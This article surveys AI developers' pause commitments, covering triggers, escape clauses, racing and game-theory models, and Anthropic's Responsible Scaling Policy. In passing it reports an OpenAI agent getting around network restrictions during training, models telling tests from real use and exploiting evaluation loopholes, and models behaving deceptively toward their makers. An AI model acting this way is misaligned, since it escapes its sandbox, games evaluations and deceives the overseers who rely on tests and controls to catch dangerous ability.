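# Conditional and unconditional pause commitments by AI developers

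## What a pause commitment is, and what it can depend on

A pause commitment is a promise by a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) to stop some part of its work for a time, under conditions it states in advance. The commitments discussed here come from frontier developers, which build models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies expect that future models may help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks, or may act against their operators' instructions, and that safeguards may not be ready in time. A pause would allow time to finish the safeguards. People disagree about whether a company should promise to pause regardless of what its competitors do or only if they pause too, since a developer that pauses alone may lose its lead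 to a less careful one.

### The work that a pause can stop

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages by which a developer gets from one model to the next. The developer first collects and cleans data. It then pretrains the model, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to process enormous amounts of text, images and other material for weeks or months. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not yet suit any particular job. In post-training, staff refine it with further training on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Then they build it into a product and put it to use inside the company, outside it, or both.

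Outsiders know least about internal use, which Kwon and Casper (2026) define in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Employees may work with versions that have fewer safeguards than the public ones, and may let a model read the company's code or start training runs. A model used only internally has no customers to report problems and no outside researchers to probe it, so regulators know only what the company chooses to disclose. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate AI research. A company that holds back a release therefore loses sales, but it may lose very little progress if it keeps using the model to build its successor.

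In 2026, developers delayed or stopped work at different stages of AI development. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January and set a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In August, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. In September, it abandoned the release of a successor to its GPT-6 Astra model, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

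Written policies can make the same distinctions. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The word "pause" is therefore vague until the company names the activity it would pause. Pacing is different from pausing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), uses the word to mean slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work keeps up, and adds that he does not mean halting training.

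### Deciding to stop and promising to stop

A company can pause without having promised to. Anthropic did so when it delayed a training run, which no incident had forced it to do. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking a promise. Discussing a possible pause commits a company to even less. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September 2026 that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. Altman had not stopped anything or promised to.

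A developer makes a pause commitment before anyone knows how much stopping will cost, because when danger arises it will also have customers waiting, investors to satisfy and expensive chips that would sit idle. But a developer that writes its own policy can also rewrite it, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Unless a law or contract enforces the commitment, its strength depends roughly on how much the company would lose, in reputation or staff, by publicly abandoning it.

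### Two early statements

OpenAI made an unusual promise of this sort in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and feared that the last stage of developing it would become a race with no time for precautions. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

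The promise in OpenAI's Charter depended on a competitor's progress and did not require any sign of danger from OpenAI's own models. It covered only safety-conscious competitors, so OpenAI remained free to race a careless one. The Charter assigned nobody to judge which projects were safety-conscious or how close they had come to building AGI. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, contains no such promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman wrote instead that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

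The second statement came from outside the companies. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research, and products already on the market, could continue.

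The letter drew 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio. No frontier developer paused, and no government intervened. In 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. About 134,000 people have signed that call.

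Amodei now favours slowing down but thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because there was little useful to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to much effect, so in his view studying them would have revealed little about the risks of later ones. He runs one of the companies that the pause would have covered, which is a reason to read him with some care. The signatories did propose using the time to agree the protocols and set up new regulators, but the letter did not make the end of the pause depend on that work. A lab could have waited six months, seen no protocols agreed, and resumed training within the terms of the letter.

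### Danger signs and competitors

In late 2023, developers began publishing another kind of policy, the if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general formula: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or development if it does not.

In the essay's example, the "if" is a model that could coach a malicious novice through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. With the model's help, the novice would have a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) only where terrorists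 would be highly unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

Everything in that example concerns the developer's own model. A promise can also depend on what other companies do, and using "conditional" for both kinds easily causes misunderstanding. It is clearer to call a promise that takes effect at a sign of danger an if-then commitment, and to call a promise conditional only if it requires competitors to act in a stated way. An unconditional commitment then applies whatever competitors do, though it may still depend on a danger sign. Carrying it out can mean a unilateral pause, in which one developer acts alone. A conditional commitment leads to a coordinated pause, which several developers make together or in response to one another.

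Some proposals combine both demands. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). The table gives one example of each combination.

| | Holds whatever competitors do | Needs competitors to act too |
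|---|---|---|
| Needs no danger sign | Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps to research its successors | The six-month pause by all key actors in the 2023 open letter |
| Waits for a danger sign | OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which barred further development of a model whose risk stayed "critical" after safeguards | Pachocki's common limits, which developers would hold to until monitoring improves |

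### What can set off a pause

The event or measurement that sets off a pause is its trigger. Recent policies and pauses supply six kinds:

- A capability threshold: the model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. In August 2026 OpenAI had early findings that Astra, then unreleased, could reach its "Critical" level in cybersecurity.
- A missing safeguard: the ability has arrived and the protection has not. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework provided in that case for a hold on release or development, or for additional protocols.
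- A failed test: OpenAI dropped the release of Astra's successor after the model did worse in safety tests.
- An incident: on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training and reached an outside chatbot, after which the company stopped the run.
- A rate of progress: capabilities grow faster than safety work, which was Altman's main reason for the August pause.
- A fixed waiting time: the clock starts when training ends, whatever the tests show, as with Anthropic's 14 days.

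A trigger is useful only if someone can observe it. The weapons example is hard to test directly, because that would mean having novices build and release a weapon. Testers use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the threshold, but a good score is much less conclusive. The Carnegie Endowment therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards due when tests show that the dangerous ability is near, rather than only once it is plainly there. Incidents are easier to recognise, at least for the company, but outsiders may never hear of one that happens during internal use.

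The developer also has to specify the trigger in advance. To show why, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* uses a hypothetical list of warning signs that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its makers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. Nobody committed to that list in 2020, and a developer might fairly reply that it has since learned which signs matter. But without a written commitment from the time, it is hard to tell whether the developer has learned this or just got used to the signs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Because that trigger is the company's own belief, outsiders cannot tell when it has been met.

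Measures can also be gamed, including by the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, and that they find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability may go undetected. One measure Pachocki suggests is perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame points out that each lab uses different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured after pretraining. A lab could therefore stay within the limit without cheating and still build a much stronger system, so Pachocki wants to combine several measures.

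Pause commitments also differ in how they let work resume. After the September incident, OpenAI extended its pause to all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to their use with tools. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done further red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. This set real conditions for restarting, although OpenAI itself decided when it had met them. The 2023 letter set a minimum duration but no test for resuming. Pachocki has outlined a test, but has named neither the first limit nor a date for it.

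### Escape clauses and marginal risk

Many if-then commitments would put a developer at a disadvantage if a competitor ignored the same danger. An escape clause lets the developer relax its promise in that situation. In the Carnegie Endowment's sample wording, a company may stop following its commitments if someone who does not follow them is close to building more capable models. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model that can coach novices in weapon-making until its safeguards work. With the clause, it may release the model anyway once a competitor without safeguards is about to overtake it.

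An escape clause makes the promise to pause depend on competitors as well as on danger. The company must still stop unless it can cite a competitor's conduct, whereas in a coordinated pause, a company that has promised to stop only if others do may continue until they join. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, so the effect of an escape clause depends heavily on who decides that a competitor is "close", and on what evidence.

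The usual justification for an escape clause is marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what competitors' models already cause. Suppose a model already on sale gives the novice in the weapons example a 10 percent chance of success, and a second company's new model would raise it to 11 percent. A 10 percent limit on total risk would require the company to hold back the new model, but the model's marginal risk is only one percentage point, so holding it back would protect almost nobody. This reasoning is sound for one release, provided that the first model is as dangerous as the second company believes. But if each developer applies it to the latest model on the market, ten releases that each add one point can raise the novice's chance from 10 percent to 20, even though every release was acceptable by marginal risk.

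## Does stopping alone help less careful developers?

Escape clauses draw on a broader argument, that a careful developer's unilateral pause leaves everyone in more danger than before. Anthropic relied on this argument in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It has four premises:

1. The developer that stops is more careful than those behind it.
2. Those behind it do not slow down when it stops.
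3. Whoever first builds a very capable model largely determines how much danger everyone faces.
4. A developer that falls behind loses its influence, along with the money and models it needs for safety research.

The argument fails if the followers are just as careful as the leader, or if they slow down too. The other two premises describe separate ways that falling behind could do harm, so only one of them has to be true.

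### Are the followers less careful?

The clearest evidence of less careful followers concerns Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, so their developers cannot enforce any safeguards after release. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, said it was probably the most capable model of this kind at the time. CAISI also found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the model refused none of the tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it in offensive hacking or in biology that could be used for weapons as well as medicine.

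These tests cover protection against misuse. They reveal little about how a company would handle a model that began to act against its instructions.

Other American developers are also much closer to Anthropic than Z.ai is, so they are more likely to overtake it if it pauses. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days of each other in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). People can reasonably disagree about which of the three is the most careful, and each company has an interest in thinking that it is.

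If three developers each refuse to pause alone because they think they are the most careful, all three continue at full speed, and at least two of them are wrong. The argument against pausing alone may still hold for the developer that really is the most careful. But a careless developer would find it just as attractive, so outsiders learn nothing about a developer's safety from hearing it make this argument. They would learn more if the developer stated in advance what evidence about its rivals would change its mind.

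### Would they keep going?

Followers owe some of their progress to the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models (distillation). Copying can be quick. Several other developers built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. Distillation might cut the computing power needed several-fold, though the evidence is patchy. Copying and distillation can help a follower catch up, but it needs inventions of its own to overtake the leader.

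A leader that stops gives its followers nothing new to copy. They could still catch up by learning from the models already on sale, but after that they would probably slow down. *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, from the Chinese blog FuneralAI, observes that Chinese models scoring close to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 appeared only after Anthropic released it.

It is uncertain how much a pause by one developer would slow the others. The newsletter Interconnects judged that distillation explained at most a small part of the strength of Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and mainly credited Moonshot's own skill. OpenAI and Google, which invented many of the field's main methods, depend even less on copying a competitor. The effect also depends on the kind of pause, because a developer that halts training but keeps selling its latest model still lets others distil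 it.

The leader's speed may also push the others to hurry. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, explains how this can become a race to the bottom. One company spends less on safety so that it can develop faster, and its competitors cut their own safety spending to keep up. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with more dangerous products. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but regulation, liability and customers' demands keep their safety standards from falling so far.

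If companies hurry because a competitor is hurrying, one company's pause might let the others slow down. It might also tempt the company in second place to try to win. Askell and colleagues expect this temptation to be strongest when the leading companies are close together, as the American developers now are.

A halt can also warn competitors. Giving up revenue over a danger shows much more convincingly than a press release that a company takes the danger seriously, and rivals who had dismissed the risk may reconsider it. This works only if they can tell that the company stopped for safety and not because a training run failed or chips arrived late. Only real halts, such as Anthropic's postponed training run, can show whether competitors respond this way.

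### Does arriving first decide the outcome?

Askell and colleagues assume that being first gives a company at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledge that there may be none. Later entrants can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. The race may also have no end point, in which case a developer that loses its position by pausing can later regain it.

Where the danger is misuse, which developer builds a model first matters less than the safeguards on each model. Suppose a careful developer is first to build a model that can break into computers, and offers it only to trusted users. Six months later, a careless developer publishes the weights of an equally able model. The careful developer has given defenders six months to repair their software, though it has not prevented the danger. Defenders may need that time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a later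 Z.ai model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. If the careful developer paused, defenders would have a shorter head start.

Being first matters much more if AI models can build more capable successors, which then do the same (recursive self-improvement). A small lead could then grow until other developers' precautions made little difference.

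How much influence a company loses by pausing depends on how long the pause lasts. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, changed hands 17 times after February 2024. Models typically stayed there for about seven weeks. Leading companies are therefore used to being overtaken, and one that spent a few weeks in second place would probably lose little influence. A company that paused for a year might lose more, because researchers who wanted to work on the best models might leave. Even then, it could keep studying the safety of the models it had.

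### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful teams would choose to be when *n* of them race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

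A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum *µ* determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. Cutting all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, so this rarely changes the winner when *µ* is large.

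Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows any capabilities, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

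*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at total safety if that figure is above 1. With *µ* = 1, full enmity and two teams, each chooses a safety level of one half, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80% do.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams are more careful because caution is less likely to make them lose the race. This supports the premise that the leader is the safest developer, but the leader's caution comes from its lead, so it would lose that caution if it fell behind.

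If every team knows everyone's capabilities, only the leader's margin over the second team, *∆*, matters. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team would have to set its own safety *∆* lower to win, which would be worth *s* − *∆* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. The leader can raise its safety until these two values are equal, at *s* = *∆*/*e*. If it went any further, the second team would cut its precautions and win. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader 0.3 ahead can raise its safety only to 0.3 before this happens. Halving the enmity doubles that limit to 0.6.

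The table applies the three formulas to races with *µ* = 2 and gives the probability of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With *µ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

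In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. This is a problem for conditional commitments, because developers that pause together have to check on each other and may learn how close the race is. They could reduce this risk by checking only whether training has stopped. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

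They do not consider a team that promises total safety whatever the others do, but their assumptions are enough to work out the result. The two-team race above ends in disaster half the time. If one team moves to total safety and the other stays at one half, the careful team wins only one race in eight, but the risk still falls from 50% to 44% because the rival is no more reckless than before. If the rival believes the promise and adjusts to it, it has less need to sacrifice safety to win. Its best safety level rises to about 0.82, and the risk drops to about 12%. The careful team then wins a third of the races and, by its own reckoning, is better off than in the original race, since its wins never end in disaster.

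In theory, this is a good argument for unconditional commitments. It depends on the promise being believable, because the careful team would gain by cutting its own precautions once the rival had relaxed. It also depends on the rival fearing disaster as much as the careful team does, because a rival that thought the danger imaginary would take the lead.

### Why a promise to pause together may hold or fail

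Askell and colleagues use a simpler model in which each company either cooperates or does not. Applying it to pauses shows when a conditional commitment can work. In the tables below, developers A and B each decide whether to pause. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's, and higher is better. The numbers are illustrative.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
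| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Assurance game, or stag hunt:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The tables differ only in what a developer gets by continuing while the other pauses. It gets 4, the best result, in the prisoner's dilemma, but 2 in the assurance game, perhaps because it fears what it would build in a hurry. The assurance game is also called the "stag hunt", after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone.

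Suppose A promises to pause if B does. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, A gets 3 by keeping its word after B has paused and 4 by breaking it. B can work this out and will not pause. In the assurance game, A gets 3 by keeping its word and only 2 by breaking it, so the promise holds without anyone to enforce it. A still has to be confident that B will pause. If *p* is the probability that it will, A should pause when

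*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Here *a* is A's payoff if both pause, *b* if A pauses alone, *c* if A continues alone, and *d* if both continue. In the assurance game, A should pause if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to pause. In the prisoner's dilemma, A should continue however likely B is to pause.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation likelier, and all five follow from the inequality. Trust raises *p*. The other four change the payoffs: a larger benefit from pausing together, a smaller loss from pausing alone, a smaller gain from exploiting someone else's pause, and a worse outcome if nobody pauses. In the assurance game, reducing the payoff for continuing alone from 2 to 1 lowers the required trust from 50% to 33%. A company that visibly trusts or distrusts another gives it a reason to respond in kind, so both trust and distrust can build on themselves.

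An unconditional commitment can also succeed in the assurance game. Once A has stopped for good, B does better by stopping too. But if B misjudges its own interests and continues, A gets 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's unconditional pause gives B its best result.

Outsiders can turn the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game by penalizing a developer that continues while the other pauses. A penalty of 2 would reduce that developer's payoff from 4 to 2. Repeating the game can have a similar effect. A developer that breaks its promise gains 1 now, but if the other never cooperates again, it loses 2 in every later round. With these payoffs, a developer has reason to keep its promise if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played once, with no later rounds in which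 to punish a broken promise.

Real developers may not agree on which game they are playing. If developer A fears a hasty victory and developer B would welcome one, only A's conditional promise to pause is sincere, so A should expect to end up pausing alone.

### How likely must overtaking be?

Whether a unilateral pause reduces the danger depends on three risks and one probability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe if it carries on. A pause would let it finish its safeguards and reduce the risk to 6%. If a rival overtakes it in the meantime, the risk is 15%. With a probability *p* that the rival overtakes, the risk after a pause is 6 + 9*p* percent. This is below 10% as long as *p* is less than

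(10 − 6)/(15 − 6) = 4/9, or about 44%.

If the rival's risk is 30%, the limit falls to 4/24, or about 17%. A less useful pause also lowers the limit. If the pause reduces the developer's own risk only to 9%, and the rival's risk is 15%, the limit is again about 17%. If the rival's risk is also 10%, the pause cannot be harmful, however likely the rival is to overtake.

The calculation assumes that nobody would overtake the developer if it carried on, which is unrealistic at the present frontier. If the rival had a 20% chance of overtaking anyway, the risk without a pause would be 11%, and the limit in the original example would rise from 44% to about 56%. Attributing the whole chance of losing the lead to a pause therefore overstates the risk that the pause adds.

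Nobody can measure these risks precisely. The formula is still useful because a developer who uses it has to say how much worse its rival is and how much safer its own model would become during the pause.

### How long a lead lasts

Public benchmarks give some idea of how quickly a rival could overtake a leading developer. Leads among American developers are short. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 stayed on top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, but no later model has led for much more than three months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, scored 161.3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 followed 47 days later with 161.0, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

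The order can even depend on a model's settings. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in November on another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leaders tie at 62 if Fable runs one setting below its maximum.

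A top-ranked model typically holds its place for seven weeks. That is roughly how soon a developer that paused would lose the lead, since a released model's score stays fixed while others improve. A rival might take somewhat longer to overtake it, because some of the models that took over may have come from the same company.

Chinese open-weight models are further behind. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures the time between each open-weight model's release and that of the earliest public closed model that scored at least as well. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports his results for 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out 93 days after the closed model it was compared with. Most of the major open-weight models were two to six months behind when they came out.

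The gap in hacking ability appears to be wider. In October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months. The UK government's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In May Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted his estimate with a Moonshot model that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks ten weeks later, although general benchmarks do not test those cyber capabilities.

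| Gap | Estimate | Pause it could absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Between leading US developers | Typically about seven weeks at the top | A few weeks |
| Closed to Chinese open-weight models, general ability | 93 days in December 2026 | About three months |
| Closed to open-weight models, hacking ability | Six to seven months in October 2026 | About six months |

These limits assume that followers take as long to cover the distance as the leaders did, but followers may be faster. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and an advocate of open models, that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones. At those rates, a four-month lag would disappear in just under three months if the leaders stopped improving. But followers would have less to copy, and a leader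 with ten times their computing power could probably regain its lead after resuming. The estimates also leave out unreleased models, so a developer's true lead may be longer or shorter than the public one.

OpenAI's two-week halt in August 2026 is shorter than any of these gaps. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining by about two months is longer than a model typically keeps the lead, and a six-month pause by one company would outlast every lead except perhaps the one in hacking. But the competitors that could overtake within weeks are other American developers, which are not clearly less careful. Developers with plainly weaker safeguards would need months. The case against a unilateral pause is therefore weak for a halt of a few weeks and becomes much stronger after about three months.

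## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its 2026 rewriting

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) could once have required a pause much longer than three months. In September 2023 the company promised to stop training and releasing more capable models if its safeguards were not ready for them. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with narrower ones, most of which depend on what competitors do. Its main reason was that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

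### How the policy worked

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, calls the RSP the first framework of its kind from an AI company. The policy consisted of if-then commitments, which Anthropic grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level had its own safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights. ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2 and applied to models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) says it deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards models that far off would need.

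Version 1.0 set out a process with four steps:

1. Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities each time effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, or after three months of further improvements.
2. It compared the results with a capability threshold. The tests had a sixfold buffer in effective compute, so that they would give a warning before a model became dangerous.
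3. If a model reached the threshold, Anthropic had to apply the next level of safeguards. For ASL-3, criminals had to be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and expert testers had to fail to get serious help with weapons from the model.
4. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to pause until they were.

In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic dropped the fixed tests and the sixfold buffer because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support such exact figures. From then on, it had to make a case that a model was still far enough from the threshold, so an unclear result in effect counted against the model.

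Anthropic also changed the thresholds. Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and operate without human help would have required stricter safeguards, but under version 2.0 this ability only prompted more tests and faster preparation. The ability to speed up AI research became a new threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the 2023 original as a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeats the sentence. The promise covers training as well as deployment and does not mention competitors. Anthropic judged whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough, so it decided when a pause would end.

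### A better kind of pause, or a way to avoid one

The policy appeared six months after the Future of Life Institute called for an immediate pause, and people who feared advanced AI disagreed about which approach was better. Supporters of the RSP saw it as a more practical kind of pause. In their view, people would only have to agree on what safeguards dangerous models would need, not on when models would become dangerous. Companies would not have to pay for precautions until they were necessary, and would have a commercial reason to finish them, since a missing safeguard could delay a profitable product.

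Some supporters wanted much more than company policies. The essay *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that voluntary action is not enough and that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. It still defends the policies on the grounds that regulators could learn from practices companies had already adopted.

Critics thought the policies might make a real pause less likely by reassuring people. In the dialogue *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?*, one participant distrusted the name because other terms in AI safety had changed their meaning. Calling the scaling "responsible" implied that the remaining risk was acceptable, and critics asked how much risk that was. Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before reaching it, but critics pointed out that it could have kept that promise by publishing an easy standard. Some wanted laws limiting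 the computing power used in training, which would not depend on anyone's judgement of what a model could do.

The critics were right to worry about ASL-4, which Anthropic never clearly defined. They were also right that the policy was not mainly a plan for a pause, at least according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the approach in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and later led the drafting of version 3 at Anthropic. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He hoped that such policies would push companies to finish their safeguards, give regulators practices to build on and create more agreement about the risks.

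### How the escape clause grew

METR's original proposal included an escape clause that let a developer continue scaling without adequate safeguards if other companies' scaling posed unacceptable risks and the developer had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

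Anthropic's first clause was much narrower. Williams and Freund report that it allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that a global catastrophe is imminent, and AI would help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would not have met that description.

Version 2.0 made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger. The sample clause in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment essay, published a month earlier, also depended on a less careful developer being close.

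Suppose a competitor that has no wish to hurt anyone is about to sell a model that can coach novices in making biological weapons, with no filter on its answers, but that would not cause an imminent global catastrophe. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would have had to keep its own similar model off the market until its safeguards were ready, whereas under version 2.0 it could have released the model with weaker safeguards. A footnote made this change and the main promise stayed the same, so a reader who skipped the footnote would have missed the difference.

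### May 2025: stricter safeguards and no pause

In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping a novice make a biological weapon was low, though it had not established that they could do so. It did not have to pause, because it considered the safeguards ready.

The most important protections were classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers and block dangerous content. Deploying them involved much of the company. Staff had to build them into its products, keep them fast and cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and make sure other companies selling access to the models used them too. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved such strong protection without something like the RSP, but he is less sure that it was worth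 the effort.

The policy had more mixed effects on security. Anthropic worked hard to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected less glamorous improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

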